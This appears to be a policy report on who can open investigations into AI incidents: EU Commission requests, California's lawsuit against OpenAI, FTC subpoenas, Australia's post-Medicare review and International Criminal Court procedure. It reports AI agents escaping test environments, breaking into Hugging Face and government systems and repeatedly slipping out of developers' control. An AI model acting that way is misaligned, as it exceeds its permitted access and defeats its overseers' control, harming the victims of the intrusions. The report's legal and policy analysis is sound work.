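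The Commission has not publicly named Google as a recipient of the incident questions. Virkkunen did mention incidents at Google DeepMind and Meta in a speech to the panel, according to Punto Informatico.

### Has the Commission opened a formal case?

As of 4 December, the Commission had not opened a formal investigation. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) explains that requests for information come before any formal investigation and may not lead to one. A company that receives a request is not yet the subject of formal proceedings and has not been found guilty of an infringement. Punto Informatico wrote in October that the Commission had opened an investigation into OpenAI and Anthropic, which is fair in everyday language because the Commission was using legal powers to find out what had happened.

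The Commission received both companies' replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (2026). On 4 December, Bloomberg reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, or possibly in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

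Bloomberg's sources also described a possible legal argument that the incidents show the companies failed to assess risks properly during internal research. Article 55 requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that arise from development. Under this argument, the Commission would not have to prove that the Hugging Face break-in met the definition of a serious incident. It would still have to deal with the exclusion for models in testing, and OpenAI could reply that a duty that applies to models on the market does not cover an experiment with an unreleased one.

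The timing of the break-ins could cause another dispute. Developers' duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026, and the Hugging Face attack happened between those dates. The Commission has not yet tested whether it can fine a company for what it did during that year.

### The cost of acting against American companies

OpenAI and Anthropic are both American, and President Donald Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target US firms. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law in July, Trump said the EU was "robbing" American companies and would pay "a very big price". Formal cases against the two companies could bring similar threats.

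It is hard to tell how much American pressure has influenced the Commission. Nearly five months passed between the Hugging Face break-in and the report of planned proceedings, but the Commission had no power to act for the first three weeks and received the companies' replies only in late November. It also fined Google despite the likely reaction in Washington. That suggests American pressure may make a case politically harder to bring without preventing it, although a single fine under an older law is limited evidence.

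Delay can also weaken later enforcement. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of several organisations that urged the Commission to use its powers early, told Tech Policy Press that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably "set the tone for years". If developers learn that the Commission will not go beyond asking questions, they have less reason to answer later questions fully.

A recall would be harder for the Commission than a fine, because European businesses also use these models. Virkkunen wants Europe to develop its own models so that it does not depend on American and Chinese ones. Until it does, a developer threatened with the withdrawal of a leading model from the EU would know that this would also harm the model's European customers.

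If 31 independent scientists from many countries backed a qualified alert about a specific risk, the Commission could more easily show that it was responding to evidence and not to a company's nationality. The Commission would also have to decide within two weeks. But the panel would first need enough evidence to persuade its own members, and the developer would probably still hold the best evidence.

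## Who can start an investigation in the United States, or in a country hit from abroad?

In September 2026, California's attorney general opened what is now the most advanced American inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in. It began without a referral, under general consumer protection law, even though the state office that receives AI incident reports had concluded that OpenAI did not have to file one. Anyone can send information to either office, but cannot make it investigate.

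A country hit by an incident from abroad has weaker options. When an OpenAI agent got into Australia's Medicare statistics portal in June, Australia had no AI regulator and no binding duty on developers to report incidents. Its police did not open an investigation.

| US body | How an inquiry can start | What the body can compel | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's Office of Emergency Services | A developer's report, which it must review, or a report from the public, which it may review | Nothing beyond the reports that developers already owe it | Concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the Hugging Face break-in |
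| California's attorney general | Own initiative | Documents by subpoena, then evidence and orders through a court | Sued OpenAI on 16 November |
| Federal Trade Commission | Own initiative | Documents and testimony | Has subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Congress | Own initiative | Nothing by letter; documents and testimony if a committee issues a subpoena | Members' letters have achieved little |
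| Super Intelligence Force | No process yet | No powers announced | Recommendations due in February 2027 |

### California's reporting route for the public

Section 22757.13 of California's Business and Professions Code, part of SB 53, requires the Office of Emergency Services to give developers and members of the public a way to report critical safety incidents. According to the text reproduced by Counsel Stack, a report includes the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved a developer's internal use of a model. The section sets no residence requirement, so a victim in another country can apparently file a report.

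An outsider will find it hard to explain why an incident qualifies, because the definition depends on things like whether a model deceived its developer, which a victim can rarely see.

The office must review reports from developers and "may" review reports from the public. Nothing in the section lets it demand logs, question staff or inspect a developer. It can pass a report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or another state agency, after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. The section doesn't list victims or foreign governments as recipients, so it gives the office no express authority to forward a report about the Medicare portal to the Australian government.

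The reports are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027 the office must produce a yearly summary with anonymous, combined figures, but only for incidents it has reviewed. If it chooses not to review a report from the public, the summary will omit that incident.

An office that cannot demand records can also do little to check whether developers report what they should. Mission Local reports that Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. She was speaking at the legislative hearing on 10 August where the office gave its view of the Hugging Face attack.

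OpenAI has since asked for a stronger law. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes its proposal to require monitoring during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past a third party's security and compromise confidential information. That description fits the Hugging Face break-in well, but a company could do the monitoring the quoted passage asks for without telling anyone what it finds.

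### How the attorney general acted without a report

California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation in early September and served OpenAI with a subpoena around the start of October. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) describes the subpoena as part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and risks involving the company. It also asks anyone who knows about this or similar incidents to contact the department. Victims, employees and researchers can therefore submit information, but this gives them no right to a decision.

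Bonta could ask how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked and how well the company had investigated the incident. According to Mission Local, the researchers from METR and Redwood Research had accepted OpenAI's condition that they not examine either question. They also looked at only 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. A subpoena is not subject to such conditions, though its recipient can contest it in court.

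California had additional leverage over OpenAI. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), relaying a POLITICO report, notes that Bonta cleared the company's restructuring in 2025 under a binding agreement. The agreement required OpenAI to make security commitments, including an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model. It does not help with an incident at Google or Anthropic.

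### The lawsuit of 16 November

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two general laws that were not written for AI.

California's first claim is under its Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it tested its models, and that it let agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. The second claim is public nuisance, which California law defines as something that harms a community or a considerable number of people. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* summarises the state's argument that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs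 its social value.

Neither claim requires the state to prove a death, an injury or $1 billion in damage, which is why Bonta could proceed when SB 53's reporting rules did not apply. The claim about misleading statements looks more conventional, because a court can compare what OpenAI promised with what it did. To accept the nuisance claim, a court would have to treat the risk to everyone connected to the internet as a harm to the community. OpenAI could answer that its agents broke into only a small number of systems.

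The state is seeking civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both defendants, the total would be $400,000. The total could be much larger if the court counted misleading statements to individual customers separately. For a company of OpenAI's size, the other remedies matter more. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the allegedly risky ones.

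According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. These incidents were not necessarily cyberattacks, and some may never have affected anyone outside the company. Bonta cannot tell them apart without details that he alleges OpenAI refused to provide. His office says the company answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

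OpenAI denies stonewalling. It says it has briefed the attorney general's office several times and has found no other incident as severe as the one involving Hugging Face (Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*). Its spokesman Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. Google, Anthropic and Meta have had similar incidents, which is relevant to whether California should sue them too, but not to whether OpenAI broke the law.

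Both sides could be right about the briefings. A company can brief officials many times and still withhold its internal records, and the company chooses what goes into a briefing.

One reason the records matter is that accounts conflict over who alerted whom. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims it learned that it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. In OpenAI's published account, its own staff found the stolen credentials and contacted Hugging Face on 20 July. Either the complaint misstates OpenAI's position or OpenAI has given two different accounts.

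A lawsuit can resolve such conflicts through discovery, in which each side can demand documents and testimony from the other under a judge's supervision. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that this process could produce a fuller account of what happened. But it could take years, and the parties could settle before a trial makes the evidence public. No court had ruled on either claim when IBTimes UK published its report.

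### Other states and private plaintiffs

Fifteen other states wrote to OpenAI about the break-in. The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* lists their demands: that OpenAI preserve all relevant records, protect employees who report unlawful or harmful conduct, and stop the kind of testing that led to the breach until it could show that the testing was safe. The letter cannot force OpenAI to stop testing. OpenAI has more reason to comply with the demand to preserve records, because a company that destroys evidence after such a warning risks penalties in any later lawsuit.

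Private groups can also go to court. A few days before California's suit, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX to halt further AI development. A private plaintiff usually has to show that the defendant's conduct injured it, which is easy for a company whose server an AI agent entered but hard for a group that speaks for the public. If the nonprofits meet that requirement, they could demand internal documents without waiting for a regulator.

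### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can open an investigation on its own initiative and demand documents and testimony. It began investigating AI developers in the summer of 2026. In mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly asking about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Later that month, according to Axios, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

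The FTC's inquiry is the broadest federal one because it covers the industry rather than a single company, but its purpose is limited to finding unfair or deceptive business practices. The agency therefore has good reason to ask whether a developer's safety promises were true. It has less reason to establish why an agent left its test environment if the developer never promised that it couldn't. Myrow notes that such investigations can take years.

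Members of the public can complain to the FTC but cannot require it to act. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, leads the investigation and belongs to the president's Super Intelligence Force, so he is helping to shape the administration's policy towards the companies he is investigating.

### Letters and bills in Congress

Mission Local reports that members of Congress have demanded key records from OpenAI "to little avail". A member's letter has no legal force. A congressional committee can issue a subpoena, but normally only with the support of its chair or a majority. A member of the minority party may therefore have no way to compel an answer.

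Congress could also create a permanent investigator. One bill would set up a federal board for AI-driven cyberattacks. Representative Ro Khanna has called for a federal institute to regulate the training method he blames for the OpenAI incident. In September, Bonta and a bipartisan group of attorneys general asked Congress to regulate large AI models. Victims cannot yet use any of these proposals to start an investigation.

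### The Super Intelligence Force

President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026 to coordinate federal AI policy under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* reports that one of the task force's main priorities is a process for companies to report incidents and for industry and government to respond. The task force is considering making reporting mandatory.

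The Super Intelligence Force has warned developers that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*), but it has announced no penalty for a company that stays silent. Trump's announcement of the task force did not specify any authority for it (El Cronista, *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*). The safety accord that six technology companies signed at the White House on 29 September is voluntary, and nothing published gives the task force a role in enforcing it.

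Political influence may still get a company to act. Clayton said the administration "immediately told Anthropic" to help the agencies whose websites its agents had used and to prevent a repeat. A company that wants federal contracts or favourable policy will probably listen. But the administration has to want to use that influence, and victims have no right to ask for it. The planned process would let companies flag their own incidents, but Clayton has not described a similar channel for victims.

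Mandatory reporting would also sit awkwardly with the president's position, since Trump has ruled out federal AI regulation.

### Could federal law override the states?

Bonta's office counts three federal attempts to stop states from regulating AI, and he opposed all of them. The House proposal described earlier would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control. If Congress overrode SB 53 without replacing it, the public would lose the channel the law provides for reporting incidents to the Office of Emergency Services.

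The lawsuit against OpenAI might survive a federal statute aimed only at state AI laws, because the Unfair Competition Law and the law of public nuisance apply to every business. A broader statute that barred states from controlling how companies develop models could block at least part of what Bonta wants, such as an order to change how OpenAI tests its agents.

SB 53 also lets California's Office of Emergency Services designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. A developer can then choose to follow the federal standard instead, but it violates California law if it makes that choice and fails to comply. In principle, this could make even voluntary federal guidance binding on a developer that opted in. The October guidance on control incidents covers many more events than SB 53, but it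 sets no binding deadline, so the office might not find it equivalent.

A federal standard does not have to require reports to the state, so if California's office designates one, the office could stop receiving reports from developers that choose to follow that standard. It would then rely mainly on reports from the public, which it would still have no power to check.

### What Australia did after the Medicare incident

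Australia's government ordered a rapid review and accepted all 18 of its recommendations in late 2026. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the government plans mandatory safety standards and a new regulator that could evaluate models itself and impose significant penalties. The review also recommended a mandatory deadline for reporting breaches and other harms caused by AI, but the government had not yet decided how long companies would have. Companies that report promptly would get some protection from penalties.

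Several of these measures are not certain to become law. UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, which relays a story from The Guardian, reports that the review asked the government to consider mandatory reporting. Accepting that recommendation therefore commits the government only to considering it. The government will also consider six duties for AI companies, including prompt notice of incidents and access for independent assessors.

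The criminal proposals are at a similarly early stage. Officials and police will look at penalties for gross breaches of the new rules and at a separate offence of failing to prevent harm. A developer could be guilty of that offence if its model did something harmful that the developer had not taken reasonable measures to prevent. Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke said nobody should be able to argue that they "did not know the computer was loaded". Prosecutors would not have to prove that anyone at the company intended the harm.

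No such offence existed in June. HeadTopics reports that the agent broke no current Australian law, and that the Australian Federal Police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. A referral would have achieved nothing if the law had a gap, but if the only problem was the missing report, the government could have made one itself, since the agent had entered government systems. Without a police investigation, nobody has tested the claim that the agent's access was lawful.

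### What could Australia compel from an American company?

Australia had very little power to investigate at the time of the incident. IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan* explains that Australia set up its AI Safety Institute with A$30 million and an advisory role, but no statutory powers. The institute could ask OpenAI for the agent's logs, but OpenAI could refuse. Australian police can ask the US government to obtain evidence from an American company, but they normally need a criminal investigation first, and Australia had none.

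The planned regulator would have more influence over a company that sells its services in Australia, which it could fine or require to provide access to its models as a condition of doing business, than over a developer with no customers or assets there. That developer's agents could still reach an Australian website. The proposed offence would also be hard to enforce against a foreign developer, because prosecutors would need to know what precautions it took, and most of that evidence would be in its files in another country. American authorities might be reluctant to help if US law had no comparable crime.

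California's lawsuit in San Francisco may therefore offer the best chance of getting OpenAI's records on the Medicare incident. The complaint refers to attacks on foreign government databases, described as storing sensitive health information, and Bonta's lawyers can demand the related files in discovery. Albanese, however, called the incident's privacy consequences minor. Australia can send evidence to Bonta's office, but it has no say in which incidents California pursues or whether the state settles.

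A foreign government can also sue on its own behalf. AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the Canadian province of British Columbia has sued OpenAI over a mass school shooting, alleging that the company failed to report the shooter's violent activity on ChatGPT. A government can start a lawsuit without the developer's cooperation, but it must already know enough to name a defendant and describe the harm, and Australia knew that much only because OpenAI emailed it.

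Suppose the hospital in the earlier example, where an agent altered forty prescriptions, is in Perth and the developer is in San Francisco. The hospital could report a crime to Australian police, send its logs to Bonta and file a public report with the Office of Emergency Services. All three could decline to investigate.

### Twenty jurisdictions without a leading developer

Australia's position before the review was typical. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, compared the rules of the EU and 19 countries that have no developer of the most capable models. They checked each reporting duty for four elements: someone to report to, an event that triggers the report, a deadline, and a consequence for not reporting.

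A review of 20 jurisdictions found 27 provisions that require or recommend incident reporting. Only three state both a deadline and a consequence. Two of those are in the EU's AI Act, and the third covers incidents with generative AI in Brazil's courts. Ten of the jurisdictions have no reporting duty of their own, although two, France and Germany, are covered by EU law. Outside the EU, no developer of a general-purpose model has a binding duty to report a serious incident.

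These figures describe the rules as of 30 July 2026, before Australia announced its plans. They cover reports, not investigations. A country with no AI reporting duty may still have police, a data protection authority or a financial regulator that can open a case under general law, as California did.

Many countries rely on such existing bodies for reporting too. India, for example, sends some reports through its national cybersecurity team, which requires them within six hours. Schwab and colleagues point out that a system adopted from another field keeps its original reporting criteria. An AI failure that leaks no personal data and interrupts no service may not meet them, however serious the consequences.

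South Korea has the lowest reporting threshold in the study. Under its financial-sector guidelines, companies should tell their financial supervisor immediately if an AI incident that could threaten the wider financial system has occurred or may occur. A bank can therefore report a concern before any harm occurs. Under the EU's Code of Practice, by contrast, the developer judges whether a near miss has seriously undermined its case that the model is safe.

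The Korean guidelines are voluntary, with no fixed deadline and no consequence for failing to report. They also apply only to financial companies, not to the developers whose models those companies use. Suppose a bank in Seoul notices that an American model keeps trying to move money without permission. The bank can alert its supervisor the same day, and the supervisor can question the bank or press it to stop using the model. Neither can make the developer hand over its test records, but the supervisor would at least know about the danger without waiting for the developer. Australia had no such warning between June and September.

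Better testing capacity does not solve the problem either. Eleven jurisdictions in the study have a body that evaluates AI models, but only the EU has given its body the power to act on what it finds. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, tests models that companies choose to submit.

A wider survey by the China-based World Internet Conference had similar results. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

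### China

Article 18 of China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI gives users the right to report a service to the authorities if they find that it breaks the rules. Article 14 requires providers to report illegal content and illegal uses that they discover. Under Article 19, officials can inspect a provider, which must explain its training data and algorithms and give technical support. Regulators can therefore act on a user's complaint and obtain evidence from the developer, but the measures do not oblige them to investigate every complaint.

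The measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Article 2 excludes companies and research institutions that develop AI without offering it to that public, so the measures might not cover an agent that escaped from an internal test. Article 20 lets the authorities block foreign services that break the rules, but blocking a chatbot would not give them the logs of an agent that had broken into a Chinese server from abroad.

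China's separate rules on cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, require the victim to report. Operators of critical infrastructure must report the more serious incidents within one hour, and most other network operators within four. If an agent caused enough damage at a Chinese company, the authorities should hear about it from that company even if the developer said nothing. The authorities would start with the victim's logs, as Hugging Face did, and might not know whose agent it was.

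## How does the International Criminal Court open a case when a state objects?

The International Criminal Court (ICC) can investigate people from a country that never joined it, even if that country objects. The court usually needs a link to a country that accepts its authority, most often because the alleged crime happened there. A member state can then refer the matter, or the prosecutor can open an investigation with the judges' permission. The court needs no such link if the UN Security Council refers the matter.

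The court has 125 member states, but the United States, Russia, China and Israel are not members. It is a poor forum for most AI incidents because it tries individuals for only four crimes: genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression. But its cases show how a small country can start an inquiry that a powerful one opposes, and how the powerful one can respond.

| Trigger | Who can use it | Link to a state that accepts the court | Judges' permission to open | Examples |
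|---|---|---|---|---|
| Referral by a member state (Articles 13(a) and 14) | Any member, alone or with others | Needed | Not needed | Ukraine |
| Referral by the Security Council (Article 13(b)) | The Council, if no permanent member vetoes it | Not needed | Not needed | Darfur, Libya |
| Own initiative, or *proprio motu* (Articles 13(c) and 15) | The prosecutor, using information from anyone | Needed | Needed | Kenya, Afghanistan, Bangladesh/Myanmar |

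### The link to a member state

The Rome Statute, the court's founding treaty, lets a member state or the prosecutor start an investigation only if the conduct happened on the territory of a state that accepts the court's authority or the accused is a citizen of one (International Criminal Court, 2021, Article 12). A ship or aircraft counts as the territory of the state where it is registered. A country that has not joined can accept the court's authority over particular crimes by lodging a declaration.

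Either link is enough, so a Russian soldier who commits a war crime in Ukraine falls within the court's jurisdiction even though Russia is not a member. Holding office gives no protection, because Article 27 applies the treaty equally to everyone, including heads of state.

The court's territorial jurisdiction also covers some crimes that begin in a non-member state, if part of the crime takes place in a member state. In 2017 hundreds of thousands of Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, fled from Myanmar, which has not joined the court, to Bangladesh, which has. The judges ruled in September 2018 that the court could consider the alleged deportation of the Rohingya, because deportation is complete only when people cross a border, and the Rohingya had crossed into Bangladesh. The judges authorised an investigation in November 2019. The prosecutor still could not charge a killing that took place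 entirely in Myanmar as a separate murder, because no part of it happened in Bangladesh.

### Referral by a member state

Under Article 14 of the Rome Statute, any member state, not just a victim, can ask the prosecutor to investigate a "situation", such as a war or a campaign of repression. The prosecutor decides whom to charge, so a government that refers a war on its own soil also exposes its own soldiers to prosecution.

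A referral has two legal advantages over a letter from a victim or a charity. The prosecutor can open an investigation without asking the judges first. If the prosecutor declines, Article 53 lets the referring state ask the judges to review that decision. The judges can ask the prosecutor to reconsider, but they cannot normally order an investigation.

A state with full standing to refer a case, including a right to reasons and a review, may still not get an investigation. In May 2010, Israeli forces raided a Comoros-registered ship carrying activists towards Gaza, and ten people died. Comoros referred the raid to the court in 2013. The prosecutor concluded that the potential cases were not grave enough, held to that view after the judges asked for it to be reconsidered, and did not open an investigation.

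The fastest use of this route was in Ukraine. Ukraine had not joined the court when Russia launched its full-scale invasion in February 2022, but it had accepted the court's authority by declaration after Russia seized Crimea. On 28 February the prosecutor, Karim Khan, said he would seek the judges' permission to investigate, and that a referral from a member state would speed things up. By 2 March, 39 states had sent referrals, and Khan opened the investigation that day. The judges issued an arrest warrant for President Vladimir Putin a year later.

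Legally, one of those 39 referrals would have been enough. The others gave the court no extra jurisdiction and no power to compel Russia, but they changed the politics. Russia could not easily single out one accuser to punish, and the governments that had signed would have found it awkward to refuse the court money, staff or evidence afterwards. Just Security's *Securing Justice for Cyber-Enabled International Crimes* describes how the court joined an investigation team with prosecutors from seven countries, which helped it collect information and coordinate quickly.

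A referral by several states does not guarantee a fast investigation, though. Six countries in the Americas jointly referred Venezuela in September 2018, and the prosecutor did not open an investigation until November 2021. The difference with Ukraine probably has more to do with the prosecutor's priorities and how clear the facts were than with how many states signed.

### Referral by the Security Council

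The Security Council can refer a situation to the court even in a country that has never accepted the court's authority, and it has done so twice. In March 2005 it voted 11 to none, with four abstentions, to refer Darfur, a region of Sudan where government forces and allied militias were attacking civilians. In February 2011 it voted unanimously to refer Libya, less than two weeks after the uprising against Muammar Gaddafi began.

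Under both resolutions, if a non-member of the court other than Sudan or Libya sent personnel on an operation the Council had authorised, only that country could try them for what they did there. The United States, which abstained on Darfur, had insisted on such protection. The Council also declined to pay for either investigation, so the court's members had to.

A veto can block a referral by the UN Security Council. In May 2014 France proposed referring the war in Syria, which is not a member of the Court. Thirteen of the Council's 15 members voted in favour, but Russia and China vetoed the resolution. Most of the alleged crimes did not take place on any member state's territory, so neither a member state nor the prosecutor could bring them before the Court without the Council.

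### The prosecutor's own initiative

Anyone, including victims and campaign groups, can send the prosecutor information. Under Article 15, the prosecutor must assess how serious the information is and may ask governments, UN bodies and others for more. Senders have no right to an investigation, but the prosecutor must tell them if their information provides no reasonable basis for one.

If the prosecutor wants to go ahead, a panel of judges called the Pre-Trial Chamber has to agree. It checks whether there is a reasonable basis to proceed and whether the case appears to fall within the court's jurisdiction. Victims can give their views to the judges at this stage. If the judges refuse, the prosecutor can ask again with new facts.

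The prosecutor first sought to open an investigation without a referral in Kenya, where more than 1,100 people died in violence after the December 2007 election. Kenya belonged to the court but neither set up a special tribunal nor referred the violence to the court, so in November 2009 the prosecutor asked the judges for permission to investigate. They gave it four months later, by two votes to one. The dissenting judge did not think the violence amounted to crimes against humanity, because he saw no organisation behind it of the kind the treaty requires.

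The Afghanistan investigation took much longer to open. Afghanistan joined the court in 2003, so the court could investigate crimes committed there by the Taliban, Afghan forces and Americans. In November 2017 the prosecutor asked for permission to open an investigation. In April 2019 the judges accepted that there was a reasonable basis to believe crimes had occurred, but they refused the request. They said an investigation would not serve "the interests of justice" because the states involved were unlikely to cooperate. Under that reasoning, governments would have benefited from obstructing the court. In March 2020 the appeal judges overturned the decision and authorised the investigation. They held that the lower chamber should not have considered the interests of justice when deciding on the request.

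The prosecutor waited four months for the judges' permission to investigate in Kenya and more than two years for permission in Afghanistan. Having that permission also gave the prosecutor an answer to accusations of acting alone.

### The tests for opening, and the ways to delay

Article 53 requires the prosecutor to consider whether there is a reasonable basis to believe that someone has committed a crime within the court's jurisdiction, whether the case would be admissible, and whether, despite the gravity of the crime and the interests of victims, there are substantial reasons to think that an investigation would not serve justice. The prosecutor must open an investigation unless these considerations show there is no reasonable basis to proceed. This requirement limits the prosecutor's freedom to drop a case for political reasons, though the prosecutor still has considerable discretion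 in judging gravity.

The admissibility rules in Article 17 mostly give priority to national courts. The ICC must leave a case to a state with jurisdiction that is genuinely investigating or prosecuting it. The ICC can take over if the state is unwilling or unable to do so, for instance because it is holding a sham trial to shield the suspect or because its courts have collapsed.

The court applied this test to two Libyan cases in 2013, with opposite results. The judges left Gaddafi's former intelligence chief, Abdullah al-Senussi, to the Libyan courts. They ruled that Libya could not keep the case of Gaddafi's son Saif al-Islam, partly because a militia was holding him and the government could not bring him to court.

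A state that objects can use the same rule to slow an investigation. When the prosecutor opens an investigation after a member state's referral or on their own initiative, they must notify the states that would normally handle the crimes. Within a month, a state can reply that it is investigating its own people and ask the prosecutor to wait. The prosecutor must wait unless the judges rule otherwise, and can review the delay after six months. In the meantime, the judges can let the prosecutor secure evidence that might disappear. Afghanistan's government made such a request in March 2020, and the judges did not allow the investigation to resume until October 2022, after the Taliban had replaced that government.

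Giving national courts priority can also encourage states to prosecute. Burke-White argues in *Proactive Complementarity (Revisited)* that the threat of an international prosecution is the court's most powerful tool for getting states to act themselves, and that the court could never try every case before it. Colombia is the usual example. The prosecutor kept it under preliminary examination from 2004 to 2021, then closed the examination under an agreement with the government that allows the court to reopen it.

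The Security Council can also pause any investigation or prosecution for 12 months under Article 16, and renew the pause as often as it likes. This requires a resolution, so a permanent member can veto a pause as well as a referral. Kenya asked for a pause in 2013 but got seven votes, two short of the nine it needed. The United States had more success in 2002, when the Council gave a year's protection to peacekeepers from states that had not joined the court. The Council renewed that protection once, but the United States dropped its request for a further renewal in 2004 when it could not find enough support.

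### Separate rules for aggression

Aggression means, roughly, launching an unlawful war, and only people who control or direct a state's political or military action can commit it. The drafters gave non-members much stronger protection from this charge than from the other three crimes. If a member state or the prosecutor starts the process, Article 15 *bis* bars the court from charging aggression by a non-member's citizens or on a non-member's territory. Members can also opt out of the court's jurisdiction over aggression.

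Where those limits do not apply, the prosecutor must first check whether the Security Council has found that an act of aggression occurred. If the Council has made no finding after six months, the prosecutor can go ahead if the judges of the whole Pre-Trial Division give permission. The Council can still refer aggression by any state, but a permanent member could veto a referral of its own war.

The court can pursue Putin for alleged war crimes in Ukraine but not for the decision to invade. The Council of Europe and Ukraine agreed in June 2025 to create a special tribunal for that decision. Amending the Rome Statute to let the court handle it would be harder. Carrie McDougall, a law lecturer, estimates that seven-eighths of the court's members would have to ratify the change.

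### When states do not cooperate

The court has no police force, so it relies on governments to arrest suspects and hand over evidence. Those governments are often the ones that objected to the investigation.

The International Criminal Court issued an arrest warrant for Sudan's president Omar al-Bashir in 2009, but he kept travelling, including to member states that had a duty to arrest him. He visited South Africa in 2015 and left freely, although a South African court had ordered him to stay. Vladimir Putin, also wanted by the ICC, visited Mongolia, another member, in September 2024. ICC judges found that both countries had broken their obligations, but they cannot fine a state. They can only report it to the other members or, if the Security Council referred the case, to the Council.

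In Kenya, the prosecutor struggled to get evidence. Two of the suspects, Uhuru Kenyatta and William Ruto, were elected president and deputy president in 2013. The prosecutor dropped the case against Kenyatta in December 2014, saying that the government had withheld records and that witnesses had been intimidated and bribed. Judges ended the case against Ruto in 2016. The prosecutor had a valid trigger, jurisdiction and judicial permission, but the cases failed because the accused were running the state that held much of the evidence.

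Cooperation can also come late. Ali Muhammad Ali Abd-Al-Rahman, a militia leader in Darfur, surrendered in 2020, and the judges convicted him in October 2025, more than 20 years after the referral. The Philippines withdrew its membership in 2019 while the court was examining killings in President Rodrigo Duterte's campaign against drugs. The judges held that they could still consider crimes from before the withdrawal, and in March 2025 a new government, by then feuding with Duterte's family, arrested him and sent him to The Hague. An open case can therefore outlast the government that is blocking it, but AI evidence may not last as long, since logs are easy to delete and a developer can retire a model.

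### American sanctions

The United States objects to the court trying citizens of countries that have not joined. *US sanctions imposed on ICC president and senior lawyer* (Massoud, 2026) quotes Secretary of State Marco Rubio's complaint that the court pursues officials "whose government has not consented to ICC jurisdiction". The court responds that it can act on crimes committed on a member's territory, according to KBC's *ICC hits back at US sanctions, vows to continue its work*.

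That answer is quite persuasive. A country doesn't need permission from a foreigner's government to try that foreigner for a murder committed within its borders. Members of the court are, in effect, sharing a power they already have. But the American objection is stronger for officials than for ordinary criminals. A sitting head of government normally has immunity in another country's courts, and non-members never agreed to Article 27, which removes that immunity before the ICC.

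The United States has gone beyond legal argument by sanctioning court officials, first individual prosecutors, as described earlier, and then judges. On 18 August 2026 it added the court's president, Tomoko Akane, and a senior trial lawyer, Abdoulaye Seye, according to AFP's *ICC says US sanctions 'flagrant attack' on court independence* (2026). On 9 October it sanctioned the whole court. AFP's *The US hits the ICC with sweeping sanctions* (2026) reported that Rubio promised to dismantle the court "piece by piece" until it no longer threatened Americans.

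Gulf News' *US sanctions on ICC* explains that the October measures freeze any assets the court holds in the United States and give American companies and individuals six months, until about 9 April 2027, to stop doing business with it. Banks, insurers and software suppliers could withdraw, which would make it harder for the court to pay staff, protect witnesses and run its detention centre. Human Rights Watch's *US Sanctions on ICC Put Global Justice at Risk* (2026) adds that companies outside the United States may also comply, for fear of losing access to American banks.

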